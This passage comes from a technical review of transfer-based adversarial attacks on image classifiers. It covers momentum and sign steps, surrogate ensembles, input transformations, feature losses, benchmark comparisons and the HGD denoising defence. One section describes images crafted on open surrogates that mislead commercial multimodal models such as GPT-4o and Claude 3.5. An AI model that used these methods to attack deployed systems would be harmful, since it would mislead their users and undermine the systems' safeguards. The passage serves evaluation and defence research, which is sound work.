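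Dong and colleagues propose that a surrogate has small regions around an image where it makes mistakes that other models do not. In their account, I-FGSM enters such a region and stays there, while momentum carries the attack past it, as a heavy ball rolls over a small dip.

As support, they measured the cosine similarity between successive changes to the image, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, and found it was higher for MI-FGSM than for I-FGSM. This is weak evidence for the mechanism, because MI-FGSM's successive running totals share all but one of their terms and would tend to point the same way whether or not the attack had escaped a poor local maximum.

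A better test is to steady the direction without momentum. In *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Spatial Momentum*, Wang, Yan and Wei (2022) averaged the gradient over 12 randomly padded and resized copies of the current image at every step, carrying nothing over from earlier steps. When transferred from Inception v3 to Inception-ResNet v2, this attack succeeded on 53.8% of the images, compared with 47.9% for MI-FGSM and 21.9% for I-FGSM. Combining the averaging with momentum raised success to 76.1% and gave the steadiest directions of the four attacks.

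So accumulation over time is not essential, and steadier directions go together with better transfer. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of steadiness, because an example that works on 12 distorted copies is also less likely to depend on the exact position of a few pixels, which would itself reduce overfitting. The averaged attack also needs 12 gradients per step instead of one.

### A larger change to the image

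Dong and colleagues mention the simpler possibility that steadier directions produce a larger change in the L2 norm. In the two-pixel example, I-FGSM's final change is (ε, 0) and MI-FGSM's is (ε, ε), which is 1.41 times as long. Both are within the same L∞ budget.

Reversals in gradient sign between steps could explain part of I-FGSM's weak transfer. If the sign of a pixel's gradient were a coin toss at each step, T steps of ε/T would typically leave that pixel about ε/√T from its original value, or 0.71ε with two steps and 0.22ε with 20. Real gradient signs are more consistent than coin tosses, but any reversals still shrink the total change.

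Perturbation size cannot explain why MI-FGSM transfers better than FGSM. FGSM changes practically every pixel value by the full ε, so its perturbation is already about as large as the L∞ budget allows. Under the same budget, MI-FGSM's attacks transferred from Inception v3 to Inception v4 on 48.8% of the images, compared with 28.2% for FGSM's.

Dong and colleagues also ran versions of the three attacks with an L2 budget equal to the length of a full FGSM change. The single-step version fooled Inception v4 on 41.0% of the images, the iterative version on 39.9% and the momentum version on 67.6%. Each iterative step had length ε/T, so an iterative attack could use the whole budget only if all its steps pointed in the same direction. The single-step change was therefore at least as long as the others. Momentum again had the highest success rate on all 12 pairs of ordinary networks. Plain iteration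 did better than a single step on six pairs and worse on the other six, so iteration harmed transfer much less consistently than under the L∞ budget.

### Steps that never settle

The 2017 tests stopped at 10 steps, and later work found that momentum only delays the decline in transfer. Tao and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with adversarial examples generated on ResNet-50, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. I-FGSM's success rate fell from 37.1% with two steps to 15.5% with 20, and MI-FGSM's success rate also fell as the number of steps grew.

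They blame the fixed step size. An ordinary gradient step becomes smaller near a maximum because the gradient itself does. A sign step does not. For pixel value i with gradient gᵢ, it can be written as

α · sign(gᵢ) = (α/|gᵢ|) · gᵢ,

so it is equivalent to a gradient step of size α/|gᵢ|, which grows without limit as gᵢ approaches zero. The attack then keeps jumping back and forth over the peak. Adding past gradients makes these reversals rarer but does not remove them.

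Their remedy keeps a separate multiplier dᵢ for each pixel value and never lets it increase. At each step, the multiplier is the smaller of its previous value and 1/|mᵢ|, where mᵢ is the running total, and the pixel moves by α·dᵢ·mᵢ. If the total shrinks, the move now shrinks too. Tao and colleagues proved that the average of the points visited approaches the maximum at a rate of 1/√T. The proof assumes that the loss is concave throughout the budget, with no separate peaks, and that α shrinks over time. Their experiments used a fixed α, and earlier work had found many separate maxima within a single image's budget. The proof also covers only the surrogate's loss, so it gives no guarantee about the target.

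With 10 steps, the change raised the transfer rate of MI-FGSM examples made on ResNet-50 from 59.4% to 67.2% on VGG-16, another convolutional network, and from 36.3% to 41.3% on Inception v3. The gains were much smaller on two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The rate rose from 12.5% to 13.4% on ViT and from 23.1% to 23.3% on PiT. Tao and colleagues tuned a step-size factor for their own method but left the older attacks at standard settings, which may account for some of the improvement.

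*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) also found small gains from adaptive scaling. Adversarial examples made on ResNet-34 with the adaptive version of MI-FGSM transferred to seven other networks 1.0 to 4.3 percentage points more often than those made with the original. Poor convergence therefore seems to be a real but fairly small part of the problem.

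An evaluator can easily handle the decline in transfer with more steps because, unlike a real attacker, they have the target model available. They can save the altered image after 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps, try each version on the target, and count the defence as having failed on that image if any version fools the model.

### Later attacks under one set of conditions

Many later attacks change how MI-FGSM computes its direction. They are hard to compare from their original papers, which use different models, settings and baselines. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 transfer attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* and ran attacks of each type under the same conditions.

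Their benchmark uses 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images, resized to 224 × 224 pixels. The budget is 16/255 and the step size 1.6/255, with 10 steps for untargeted attacks. For attacks that alter the gradient, the surrogate is always ResNet-50. The targets include seven other ordinary models: VGG-16, MobileNet v2, Inception v3 and the transformers ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin. The benchmark also includes five defences. Any altered image that the target misclassifies counts as a success, even if the target would have misclassified the original.

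Several of the attacks that they compared differ from MI-FGSM in ways that are simple to describe:

- **NI-FGSM** uses Nesterov momentum. It computes the gradient at xₜ + α·μ·gₜ, roughly where the accumulated direction is about to take the image, so it can correct the direction earlier.
- **VMI-FGSM** uses variance tuning. It samples points near the current image and finds the difference between their average gradient and the gradient at the image itself. It adds this difference to the next gradient before updating the running total, which reduces the influence of any one point.
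- **GNP and PGN** penalise the size of the gradient, so they favour places where the loss is high but changes slowly. The exact penalty requires second derivatives, which both attacks approximate by comparing gradients at nearby points.
- **RAP** first finds the small extra change that lowers the loss most and then computes the gradient there. It tries to raise the worst loss in a neighbourhood as well as the loss at one point.
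- **MEF** has a similar aim and uses samples of the neighbourhood to approximate its worst points. It reuses gradients between the two parts of the calculation to save time.

The table gives success rates on four of the ordinary targets and the mean over all seven. The means leave out ResNet-50 and the defences, but the benchmark's own averages include both.

| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin | Mean of seven |
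|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% | 28.5% |
| I-FGSM | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% | 19.6% |
| MI-FGSM | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% | 34.3% |
| NI-FGSM | 66.5% | 38.9% | 15.4% | 29.7% | 37.6% |
| GNP | 68.9% | 45.8% | 16.9% | 36.4% | 42.7% |
| VMI-FGSM | 70.8% | 57.3% | 31.9% | 53.5% | 54.6% |
| RAP | 87.8% | 63.0% | 23.8% | 53.7% | 58.4% |
| PGN | 88.7% | 85.5% | 50.1% | 73.6% | 75.7% |
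| MEF | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 88.3% | 86.7% |

The pattern from 2017 holds with newer targets. I-FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of the images but transferred less often than FGSM to all seven other models. FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on only 49.2%, a lower rate than on VGG-16. MI-FGSM transferred better than both, although it still failed to fool the transformers on most images. Liang and colleagues found a similar result for ConViT, another vision transformer, which plain MI-FGSM from ResNet-50 fooled on 13.7% of the images.

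Newer attacks were not always better. Of the 21 gradient-based attacks the benchmark lists after VMI-FGSM, 10 had a lower mean on the seven ordinary models. Three of those, I-FGS²M, AI-FGTM and VA-I-FGSM, were also below MI-FGSM. AI-FGTM, which replaces the sign with a smoother function and adapts the step size, had a mean of 31.5%. AdaMSI-FGM, which adapts momentum and step size to correct the convergence problem, reached 37.7%, slightly above MI-FGSM and far below VMI-FGSM. Wang, Ge and colleagues see such results as a sign that some papers had compared their attacks with overly weak baselines.

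The comparison is limited because it fixes the number of steps at 10 but not the number of gradients. VMI-FGSM computes several gradients per step, while MI-FGSM and AI-FGTM compute one, so an attack that does worse than VMI-FGSM may simply have used less computation. This is less likely to explain why an attack does worse than MI-FGSM. The benchmark recommends that papers report how much computation an attack uses, which would help readers tell whether an attack does better because of a better idea or because it samples more gradients.

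### Do flat maxima transfer better?

The success of MEF and PGN suggests another explanation. If the target's loss surface is similar to the surrogate's but slightly shifted, an image on a narrow peak of the surrogate's loss may miss the corresponding peak on the target. An image on a broad peak would still have a high loss on the target.

Suppose the source model's loss has two peaks. One has height 5 and falls linearly to zero at a distance of 0.05, while the other has height 4 and falls linearly to zero at 0.5. An attack that only maximises the loss ends at the first peak. If the target model's loss surface is the same but shifted by 0.1, the target's loss at that point is zero. At the point of the second peak, it is 4 × (1 − 0.1/0.5) = 3.2.

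An attack has to keep the loss high as well as seek flatness, because an image that a model classifies correctly with great confidence can also lie in a flat region. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) makes this point and adds that doing both is difficult.

The benchmark only partly supports the flatness explanation. GNP and PGN both penalise the gradient's size, yet GNP averaged 42.7% and PGN 75.7%, so how an attack pursues flatness clearly matters a great deal. Attacks that seek flat regions also often use gradients from several nearby points. VMI-FGSM, which has no explicit flatness penalty, gained about 20 points over MI-FGSM by using neighbouring gradients. Averaging may favour flat regions indirectly, since a narrow peak contributes little to the average over its surroundings, but it may also help by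 making the attack's direction less erratic.

For several years, the evidence linking flat maxima to transferability was purely experimental. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023), which introduced PGN, acknowledged that a theoretical explanation was missing, as did *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024), which introduced MEF.

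Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, then proved a bound. They treat the surrogates and the targets as samples from two distributions of models, and measure an attack's risk of failing on each. In outline,

risk on targets ≤ measured risk on surrogates + sharpness penalty + discrepancy penalty.

The sharpness penalty is smaller when the example lies in a flat region. Flatness does not reduce the discrepancy penalty, which measures how differently the surrogates and targets respond to adversarial examples. A very flat example computed on ResNet-50 may therefore still fail to fool a transformer with a different design and training method.

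The bound gives a reason to seek flatness and varied surrogates together, but it does not prove that flatness caused the gains in the benchmark. It is also of little use to an attacker with one surrogate. Zheng and colleagues start from the PAC-Bayes theorem, a standard result in learning theory. Its correction term has n − 1 in the denominator, where n is the number of sampled models, so the term becomes infinite when there is only one.

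### Why targeted transfer takes hundreds of steps

An untargeted example transfers if the target model misclassifies it, even if the surrogate gives it a different wrong label. In a targeted attack on an ImageNet classifier, both models must assign the same one of 999 wrong labels. The changed image needs features that lead different models to assign that label, so moving it across the nearest decision boundary is not enough.

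Researchers long thought targeted transfer from simple attacks was nearly impossible. In 2017, Dong and colleagues thought it impossible with one surrogate on ImageNet. Even with six surrogates, a budget of 48/255 and 20 steps, MI-FGSM produced the chosen label on at most 17.6% of images against an ordinary target model.

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, showed that the small number of steps was partly responsible. Researchers had typically used 20 or fewer, following the practice for untargeted attacks. Zhao and colleagues found that untargeted attacks soon reached their best transfer rate, while targeted ones kept improving for far longer. Comparing targeted attacks after 20 steps could therefore rank them by how quickly they improved at first rather than by how well they eventually transferred.

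More steps helped most when the attack also varied its input. Randomly resizing and padding the image at each step gave substantial targeted transfer, whereas momentum alone made little difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that momentum can steady the attack's direction but cannot aim it more accurately at a particular class. This limits the earlier result, because steadier directions help much more when any wrong answer counts as a success.

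The loss function also matters. In a targeted attack, the cross-entropy gradient shrinks once the surrogate assigns the target label a high probability, just as it shrinks in an untargeted attack when the correct label has a high probability. Zhao and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with −z_t, the negative of the target label's logit. The derivative of this loss with respect to z_t is always −1, so the attack can keep raising the logit long after the surrogate predicts the target label.

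Sign steps use only the sign of each gradient component, so the shrinking gradient cannot be the whole explanation. The gradients of the two losses also point in different directions. Minimising cross-entropy raises the target's logit relative to the classes that still have appreciable probability, while minimising the logit loss raises the target's logit regardless of the others.

*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) tracked the logits of 50 examples during an attack on ResNet-50. Under cross-entropy, the target's logit and its lead over the other classes rose quickly in the first few steps. The logit loss kept raising both, and the examples it produced transferred to VGG-16 much more often. It also raised the logits of some other classes.

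Benchmarks now allow for this slower progress. Wang, Ge and colleagues give targeted attacks 300 steps, compared with 10 for untargeted ones. Attacks on commercial models that accept both images and text also succeed more often with hundreds of steps. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports tests on six such models, with 100 pairs of source and target images each. The mean success rate rose from 69.5% with 100 steps to 85.5% with 300.

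Further steps brought no consistent gain. At 400 steps, success fell on all six models, to a mean of 82.5%, and at 500 the mean recovered to 84.5%. With 100 pairs per model, the one-point difference between 300 and 500 steps is too small to separate from chance. The 16-point gain between 100 and 300 steps is large enough to separate from chance, so a targeted test that stopped at 100 steps would have made these models look considerably safer than they were.

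## What else makes a transfer attack strong?

Momentum changes how an attacker uses one surrogate's gradients. The attacker can also combine several surrogates, alter the image before computing each gradient, choose a different loss or retrain the surrogate. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, MI-FGSM examples made on ResNet-50 fooled the seven other ordinary models on an average of 34.3% of the images, while the best attack that also transforms the image reached 96.5%.

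### Several surrogates at once

An image that fools several models is less likely to depend on a quirk of any one of them. To attack K surrogates together, the attacker gives each a weight wₖ, with the weights summing to 1, and combines their outputs into a single loss. Dong and colleagues compared three ways of doing this. In the table, lₖ(x) is the logits of surrogate k, pₖ(x) is its probabilities and Jₖ is its loss. The subscript y marks the true class.

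| What the attack averages | Combined loss | Weight on B relative to A in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | −log [softmax(Σₖ wₖ·lₖ(x))]_y | 1 |
| Probabilities | −log Σₖ wₖ·[pₖ(x)]_y | 43 |
| Losses | Σₖ wₖ·Jₖ(x, y) | 356 |

Suppose an attack uses two equally weighted surrogates on a two-class problem. Surrogate A still classifies the input correctly, with the true class's logit 6 above the wrong one's. The attack has already fooled surrogate B, where the wrong class leads by 2. The attacker now needs to fool A, but a model that is confident in the true class contributes almost nothing to the cross-entropy gradient, so averaging the losses puts 356 times as much weight on B as on A. Averaging the logits before the softmax gives both surrogates the same weight.

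Dong and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their results fit it. They computed examples on three networks and tried them on a fourth, with a budget of 16/255 and 10 steps for the iterative attacks. Averaging the logits gave the highest success on the held-out network in all 12 combinations of network and attack. These are the results with averaged logits:

| Held-out network | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
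|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 45.7% | 72.1% | 87.9% |
| Inception v4 | 39.9% | 61.0% | 81.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 38.8% | 54.4% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 35.9% | 43.5% | 69.6% |

Iteration helped on all four networks, even without momentum, whereas with a single surrogate it had usually weakened transfer.

### Attacking ensemble adversarial training

Ensemble adversarial training is a defence aimed at transfer attacks. In ordinary adversarial training, the model supplies its own adversarial examples, so it can learn to produce weak examples instead of resisting strong ones. Ensemble adversarial training adds examples computed on other models, which the training cannot influence. In 2017, Dong and colleagues considered networks trained this way the most robust available for ImageNet. MI-FGSM with one surrogate fooled these networks on at most 26.1% of the images.

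They then held out one defended network at a time and attacked the other six networks together, averaging their logits and using 20 steps. On a held-out version of Inception v3, FGSM succeeded on 15.0% of the images, I-FGSM on 18.7% and MI-FGSM on 40.3%. MI-FGSM reached 37.6% and 23.3% on the other two defended networks. The six surrogates always included two with the same kind of defence as the held-out network, so an attacker who had only ordinary networks might have done worse.

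The same approach won the untargeted attack contest at the NIPS 2017 conference. Dong and colleagues' entry ran MI-FGSM on eight networks, four of which had adversarial examples in their training data.

### How success grows with the number of surrogates

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, increased the number of surrogates from 1 to 64. They made targeted examples from 100 images, with five possible target classes and a budget of 8/255, and tried them on image classifiers outside the ensemble. The success rate roughly followed

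success rate = α · log T + C,

where T is the number of surrogates and α and C depend on the target model and the conditions. Each doubling of T therefore adds about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds 8 points, going from 1 surrogate to 64 adds 48, and the next 8 points require another 64 surrogates. The rule must fail eventually, because success cannot exceed 100%. With few surrogates, the results also varied widely with which models Liu and colleagues happened to pick.

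Liu and colleagues also proved that, if surrogates are drawn independently from one population of models, the example's average loss over that population approaches the best possible value at a rate of 1/T. They treat the proof as motivation for the experiment, not as an explanation of the logarithmic rule, because real surrogates share training data and design ideas and so aren't independent.

Large ensembles created a new problem for MI-FGSM. As Liu and colleagues added models, the surrogates' gradients increasingly cancelled out, and their average shrank towards zero. A sign step still moves every pixel by the full step size, but its direction then depends on the small values left over, which few surrogates agree on. For their main experiments, they instead used an attack that includes the common weakness method (CWA), which encourages the surrogates' gradients to point the same way.

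That remedy may matter only for large ensembles. Wang, Ge and colleagues made adversarial examples by attacking four convolutional networks together, then tested them on four vision transformers. A plain ensemble succeeded on 54.4% of the images on average, compared with 22.8% for MI-FGSM using ResNet-50 alone. CWA reached 39.7%. The best method, MBA, reached 71.0% by fine-tuning a surrogate once and sampling many slightly different versions of it.

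Adding surrogates was not enough for targeted transfer, which is harder. In the benchmark's targeted test, the plain ensemble produced the chosen label on less than 1% of the images for each transformer, even with 300 steps, while MBA averaged 40.7%.

An attacker who can query the target can also tune the ensemble to it. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) reports that the success rate of targeted attacks rose as the ensemble grew from 4 surrogates to 10 and 20. With 20 surrogates, almost every attack succeeded within 50 queries.

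### Transforming the image

Attackers with only one surrogate can get some of the benefit of an ensemble by changing what that surrogate sees. A typical attack of this type repeats four steps:

1. Make N copies of the current image xₜ and apply a random transformation tⱼ to each.
2. Compute the loss on each copy and trace its gradient back through the transformation to the pixels of xₜ.
3. Average the gradients: g = (1/N) · Σⱼ ∇ₓJ(θ, tⱼ(xₜ), y).
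4. Give this average to MI-FGSM in place of the ordinary gradient, then take a step and clip as usual.

The transformations affect only the gradient calculation. The attacker submits the altered image itself, without resizing or rotating it.

The idea came partly from a defence. Researchers found that randomly resizing and padding an input could spoil adversarial examples, then used the same operations to make examples that still work after them. In *Defense-guided Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2020) measured the effect on Inception v3 by shifting, scaling and rotating finished examples. The surrogate's loss on ordinary iterative examples fell sharply, which means the attack had relied on exact pixel positions. The loss changed much more slowly for examples made with random resizing and padding.

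The table describes some of these attacks and gives their mean success on the benchmark's seven ordinary target models, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Attack | What it does before computing the gradient | Mean of seven |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Nothing | 34.3% |
| TIM | Shifts the image slightly | 31.1% |
| SIM | Multiplies the pixel values by several factors | 48.5% |
| DIM | Resizes the image at random, then pads it to a fixed size | 50.9% |
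| DEM | Averages over several copies resized by different amounts | 76.4% |
| SIA | Splits the image into blocks and transforms each differently | 81.0% |
| BSR | Shuffles the blocks and rotates them slightly | 84.5% |
| L2T | Learns which combination of transformations to use at each step | 85.5% |
| OPS | Samples many transformations and adds random perturbations | 96.5% |

TIM blurs a single gradient instead of computing one for every shifted copy of the image. Shifting an image a few pixels shifts its gradient by roughly the same amount, so the blur approximates the average over many shifts. Blurring lowered the attack's success rate on undefended models but raised it from 13.3% to 32.3% on a classifier protected by DiffPure, a diffusion-based purifier. An attack's rank on undefended models is therefore a poor guide to its strength against a defence.

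The ranking also depends on the attacker's goal. In the benchmark's targeted test, OPS averaged 23.7% on the same seven models, while L2T averaged 77.6%.

A transformation has to vary the image but leave it recognisable to the surrogate. Liang and colleagues moved the four corners of the image at random, which imitates a change of viewpoint. For attacks built on ResNet-50 and tested on the transformer ConViT, this raised the success rate from 13.7% to 49.3%. Transformations that keep parallel lines parallel reached 41.3%, and elastic warping, which can bend the image freely, reached 23.0%. As the corner movements grew larger, mean success on eight models, including the surrogate, rose from 76.2% to a peak of 82.9%, then fell to 78.1%.

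Combining different transformations can make an attack stronger. Liang and colleagues made each of the 20 copies with either their own method or SID, chosen at random. SID resizes the image and moves it around the frame. The mixture averaged 85.5% success, compared with 82.9% and 82.2% for the two methods separately, using the same number of copies. Using an ensemble of four surrogates instead of a single one also raised the mixture's mean success on four transformers from 71.5% to 88.1%.

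### Losses on intermediate features

Cross-entropy depends on a network's final output, which reflects that network's particular decision boundaries. Different networks are more likely to share the features that earlier layers compute, such as textures and object parts, so a feature-level attack tries to disrupt an intermediate layer.

The feature importance-aware attack (FIA) first estimates which features support the correct answer. It masks random parts of the image many times and averages the gradient of the model's output with respect to each feature. This gives a weight Δᵢ for feature i, and the attack then minimises

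Σᵢ Δᵢ · fᵢ(x′),

where fᵢ(x′) is the feature's value on the altered image. Averaging over masks is meant to remove features that matter only because of some accidental detail.

FIA averaged 39.4% on the benchmark's ordinary targets, only five points above MI-FGSM with cross-entropy. Better feature weights raised the mean much further, to 65.3% for RPA, which masks patches of several sizes, and 80.7% for BFA, which tries to separate features specific to the surrogate from those that other models share. An attack that moves the loss to an earlier layer therefore also needs to find the right features to transfer well.

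BFA's success rate in the targeted test was only 3.7%. It damages the features of the original object, which is enough to cause some wrong answer but does little to create the features of a chosen class. CFM, a targeted attack that mixes in features from other clean images while computing the gradient, reached 47.6%. The mixing makes it harder for the attack to succeed through a fragile combination of the surrogate's features.

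An attacker can also use a feature-level loss to train a separate network that generates the perturbations. LTP trains such a generator to push an image's features as far as possible from their original values, and its untargeted attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time on average. Once the generator is trained, the attacker does not need to run an optimisation for each image.

### Choosing or retraining the surrogate

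A surrogate only has to supply useful gradients, so the attacker can change it. Some methods change only the backward calculation. SGM takes more of the gradient from a residual network's skip connections, which carry signals past groups of layers. LinBP treats certain non-linear layers as linear when passing gradients back through them. In the benchmark, SGM had a mean of 47.2% and LinBP 48.5%.

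Retraining the surrogate can achieve more. DRA fine-tunes it so that its gradients match the directions in which images become more or less typical of their class. An attack that follows these gradients moves the image away from where real images of that class are common, which should affect any model trained on similar data. DRA's success rate averaged 88.2% on the ordinary models. On an adversarially trained model it was 70.8%, the highest for any untargeted attack in the benchmark. Most attacks scored between 40% and 50% on that model, and much of that probably comes from images it misclassifies even without an attack, which the benchmark counts as successes.

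Adversarial training is designed as a defence, but it can also produce good surrogates. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 network designs adversarially and compared them with ordinary versions. The main comparison used four small surrogates and eight larger targets, each in both versions. They attacked 2,000 ImageNet images with a momentum attack at a budget of 16/255. The table gives the targets' mean accuracy, so a lower figure means better transfer.

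| Surrogate | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Changing the surrogate lowered the accuracy of ordinary targets by about six points and that of adversarially trained targets by 35. Testing the defended models with only ordinary surrogates would have made them seem more robust to transfer than undefended ones. Ordinary surrogates worked well in some closely related pairs, such as DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201, but an attacker may not know the target's design.

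Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained models rely on features such as an animal's head and legs, which different models would share more often, while ordinary models rely more on local texture. They base this explanation on which pixels influenced a few of the models, so it is much less well supported than the effect itself. They trained with a budget of only 2/255, and their DenseNet-121 was 63.5% accurate on unaltered images and 13.3% accurate under 20 steps of PGD at 4/255, so the result may not extend to much more robust surrogates.

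### Unfair comparisons

Papers often compare attacks using the same number of steps, although one step can require anywhere from a single gradient to hundreds. Liang and colleagues measured the computing time on one graphics card. BSR, with 20 copies per step, took 0.73 seconds per image, while L2T, with up to 225, took 8.13. L2T leads BSR by one percentage point in the benchmark but takes about 11 times as long.

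Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) argue in *SoK* that attackers care about the success they can get in the time available. They ran targeted attacks on DenseNet-201, first for 100 steps each and then for 30 minutes per batch of images. After 100 steps, MI-FGSM with random resizing and padding was slightly less successful than SMI-FGSM, which averages gradients over several transformed copies of each image. But the resizing attack ran nearly twice as fast and was more successful when both had the same time. Its success rate rose from below 20% at the usual 40 steps to nearly 80%.

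Giving attacks equal time doesn't settle when to stop them. In the same tests, the attacks fooled the surrogates on almost every image very early, while success on the target was still low, so stopping then would have wasted most of their potential. Waiting for the surrogate's loss to level off was not reliable either. Against an adversarially trained Inception v3, untargeted success peaked after about ten steps, although the surrogate's loss continued to rise.

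A weak baseline can make a new method look better than it is. ODS-RGF, a query attack that uses four surrogates, needed 1,242 queries on average. It was originally compared with Square Attack, which needed 2,317 but had no surrogates. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates by first trying transferred examples and using queries only where those failed. Square Attack then needed only 117 queries on average, and every attack succeeded.

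Transfer attacks have the same problem. In the benchmark, nine of the 15 input-transformation attacks listed after DEM had a lower mean than DEM on the seven ordinary models. Wang, Ge and colleagues note that some papers compared input-transformation attacks only with gradient-based ones, which are usually weaker. They recommend comparing methods within a family first, then checking whether methods from different families work together.

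Model weights also affect the results. The widely used torchvision library now offers ResNet weights trained with stronger data augmentation, and these models are more robust than the old versions. An attack tested on the old weights can therefore appear stronger than one tested on the new weights. Other details of the set-up matter too. With a budget of 16/255 and 10 steps, MI-FGSM from ResNet-50 to Inception v3 succeeded on 37.4% of the images in the benchmark and 53.0% in Liang and colleagues' tests, which used a different image resolution and step size and may have used different weights. This gap is larger than many of the improvements papers report, so copying a baseline's figure from another paper is unsafe.

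Finally, many studies never save their adversarial examples as image files. Attack code stores fractional pixel values, and saving them in an ordinary image file rounds them. For example, a step of 1.6/255 moves a pixel from level 100 to 101.6, which the file stores as 102. Saving as JPEG changes the values further because the format discards fine detail. Some examples may stop working after these changes, so Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend saving every image and loading it again before testing.

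### Transfer to deployed models

Commercial models that accept images and text are a demanding test because the attacker knows neither their design nor their training data, but images altered using a single ResNet-50 can still cause errors. Liang and colleagues altered 100 ImageNet photographs and asked each model to name the main object. With their strongest combination of transformations, GPT-4o answered wrongly on 75 images and Claude 3.5 on 82. When asked instead whether the image showed the true object, yes or no, the models answered wrongly on 57 and 61 images respectively. Some of these errors may not be due to the attack, because a model can also answer wrongly about an unaltered photograph, particularly when the correct label is a single breed of dog.

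Making a commercial model describe something the attacker chooses is harder than just fooling it. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) used three CLIP image encoders as surrogates. CLIP models learn to match pictures with text, and many models that accept images contain an encoder of this type. The attack fooled Claude 3.5 on 67% of the images but produced the intended content on only 26%. An earlier method reached 52% and 7%.

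Larger ensembles have produced much higher targeted success rates on some models. Liu and colleagues used a group of CLIP encoders as surrogates and achieved rates above 90% on GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo and above 80% on other commercial models. These rates are not directly comparable with those for Claude 3.5 because the studies used different images, targets and criteria for success.

Some recent attacks combine several of the methods above. The attack in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* uses several encoders and adjusts their weights as it runs. It pulls the altered image's features towards those of a target picture, both for the whole image and for groups of small patches. It also varies brightness and colour balance before computing each gradient. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found that direct transfer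 was less effective on commercial models than on open ones. For its tests on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4, it added random resizing and an ensemble.

Success rates on older models may not carry over to their successors. *A Second Look at Transferable Vision-Language Attack Pipeline* (2026) describes attacks that use an open model as the surrogate and alter both an image and its caption. The small GPT-5 models resisted these attacks better than the small GPT-4.1 models did.

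## What did successive tests of one denoising defence show?

Researchers have tested the high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) both with transfer attacks and with PGD on the whole defended system, and its reported accuracy has ranged from 95% to 0%. Liao, Liang and colleagues introduced HGD in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), and it won the main defence competition of that year. It is still a common target for new attacks. For example, *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) tests against five defences, including HGD.

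### Why cleaning the pixels was not enough

HGD puts a second neural network, the denoiser, in front of a trained image classifier and leaves the classifier unchanged. The denoiser is a U-Net, which shrinks the image in several stages to find large-scale patterns and then enlarges it again. Direct connections carry fine detail from each shrinking stage to the enlarging stage of the same size. The U-Net estimates the adversarial noise n(x′) in an input x′ and subtracts it:

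x̂ = x′ − n(x′).

An earlier design had no such connections and had to redraw the whole image. It reduced accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs from 76.7% to 58.3%, while the U-Net reduced it to 75.3%.

Liao and colleagues first trained the U-Net to make the cleaned image match the original pixel by pixel, using the loss ‖x̂ − x‖₁. On images altered by up to 16/255, the average difference from the original fell from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but this did not improve the classifier's accuracy, which was 13.8% with the denoiser and 14.4% without it.

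To find out why, they measured how far the remaining noise disturbed each layer of the classifier. If fₗ(x) is the output of layer l, the relative disturbance is

Eₗ = ‖fₗ(x̂) − fₗ(x)‖₁ / ‖fₗ(x)‖₁.

They averaged this over 30 adversarial images. The disturbance was small at the pixels but grew from layer to layer. At the top layer it was close to that of uncleaned adversarial images and much higher than that of images with random noise. Liao and colleagues called this the error amplification effect.

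Their remedy was to train the denoiser on the disturbance near the top of the classifier:

L = ‖fₗ(x̂) − fₗ(x)‖₁.

During training, the original and the cleaned image both pass through the classifier, and only the denoiser changes to bring the two outputs closer. The feature-guided version compares outputs of the last convolutional layer, and the logit-guided version compares the logits. Neither needs the correct labels. A third version, guided by class labels, uses the ordinary classification loss instead.

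The logit-guided denoiser produced images with more pixel noise than the adversarial images it received. When Liao and colleagues plotted the noise it subtracted against the noise the attack had added, the fitted line had a slope above 1, so the denoiser over-corrected on average. They concluded that HGD removes some of the attacker's perturbation and adds its own, which makes the image easier to classify.

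### The designers' own tests

Liao and colleagues trained HGD on 210,000 adversarial images made from 30,000 photographs. They generated these images with FGSM and with two to eight steps of I-FGSM, attacking three networks separately or together, with perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 16/255. They tested HGD on 10,000 other photographs.

For the attacks they called white-box, they computed examples with FGSM on Inception v3, the classifier that HGD protected, and with four steps of I-FGSM on a group of three networks that included Inception v3. For the transfer attacks, they used the same two methods on Inception v4, which was not used in training. The table gives accuracy at budgets of 4/255 and 16/255.

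| Defence | Unaltered | "White-box", 4 | "White-box", 16 | Transfer, 4 | Transfer, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| Pixel-guided denoiser | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
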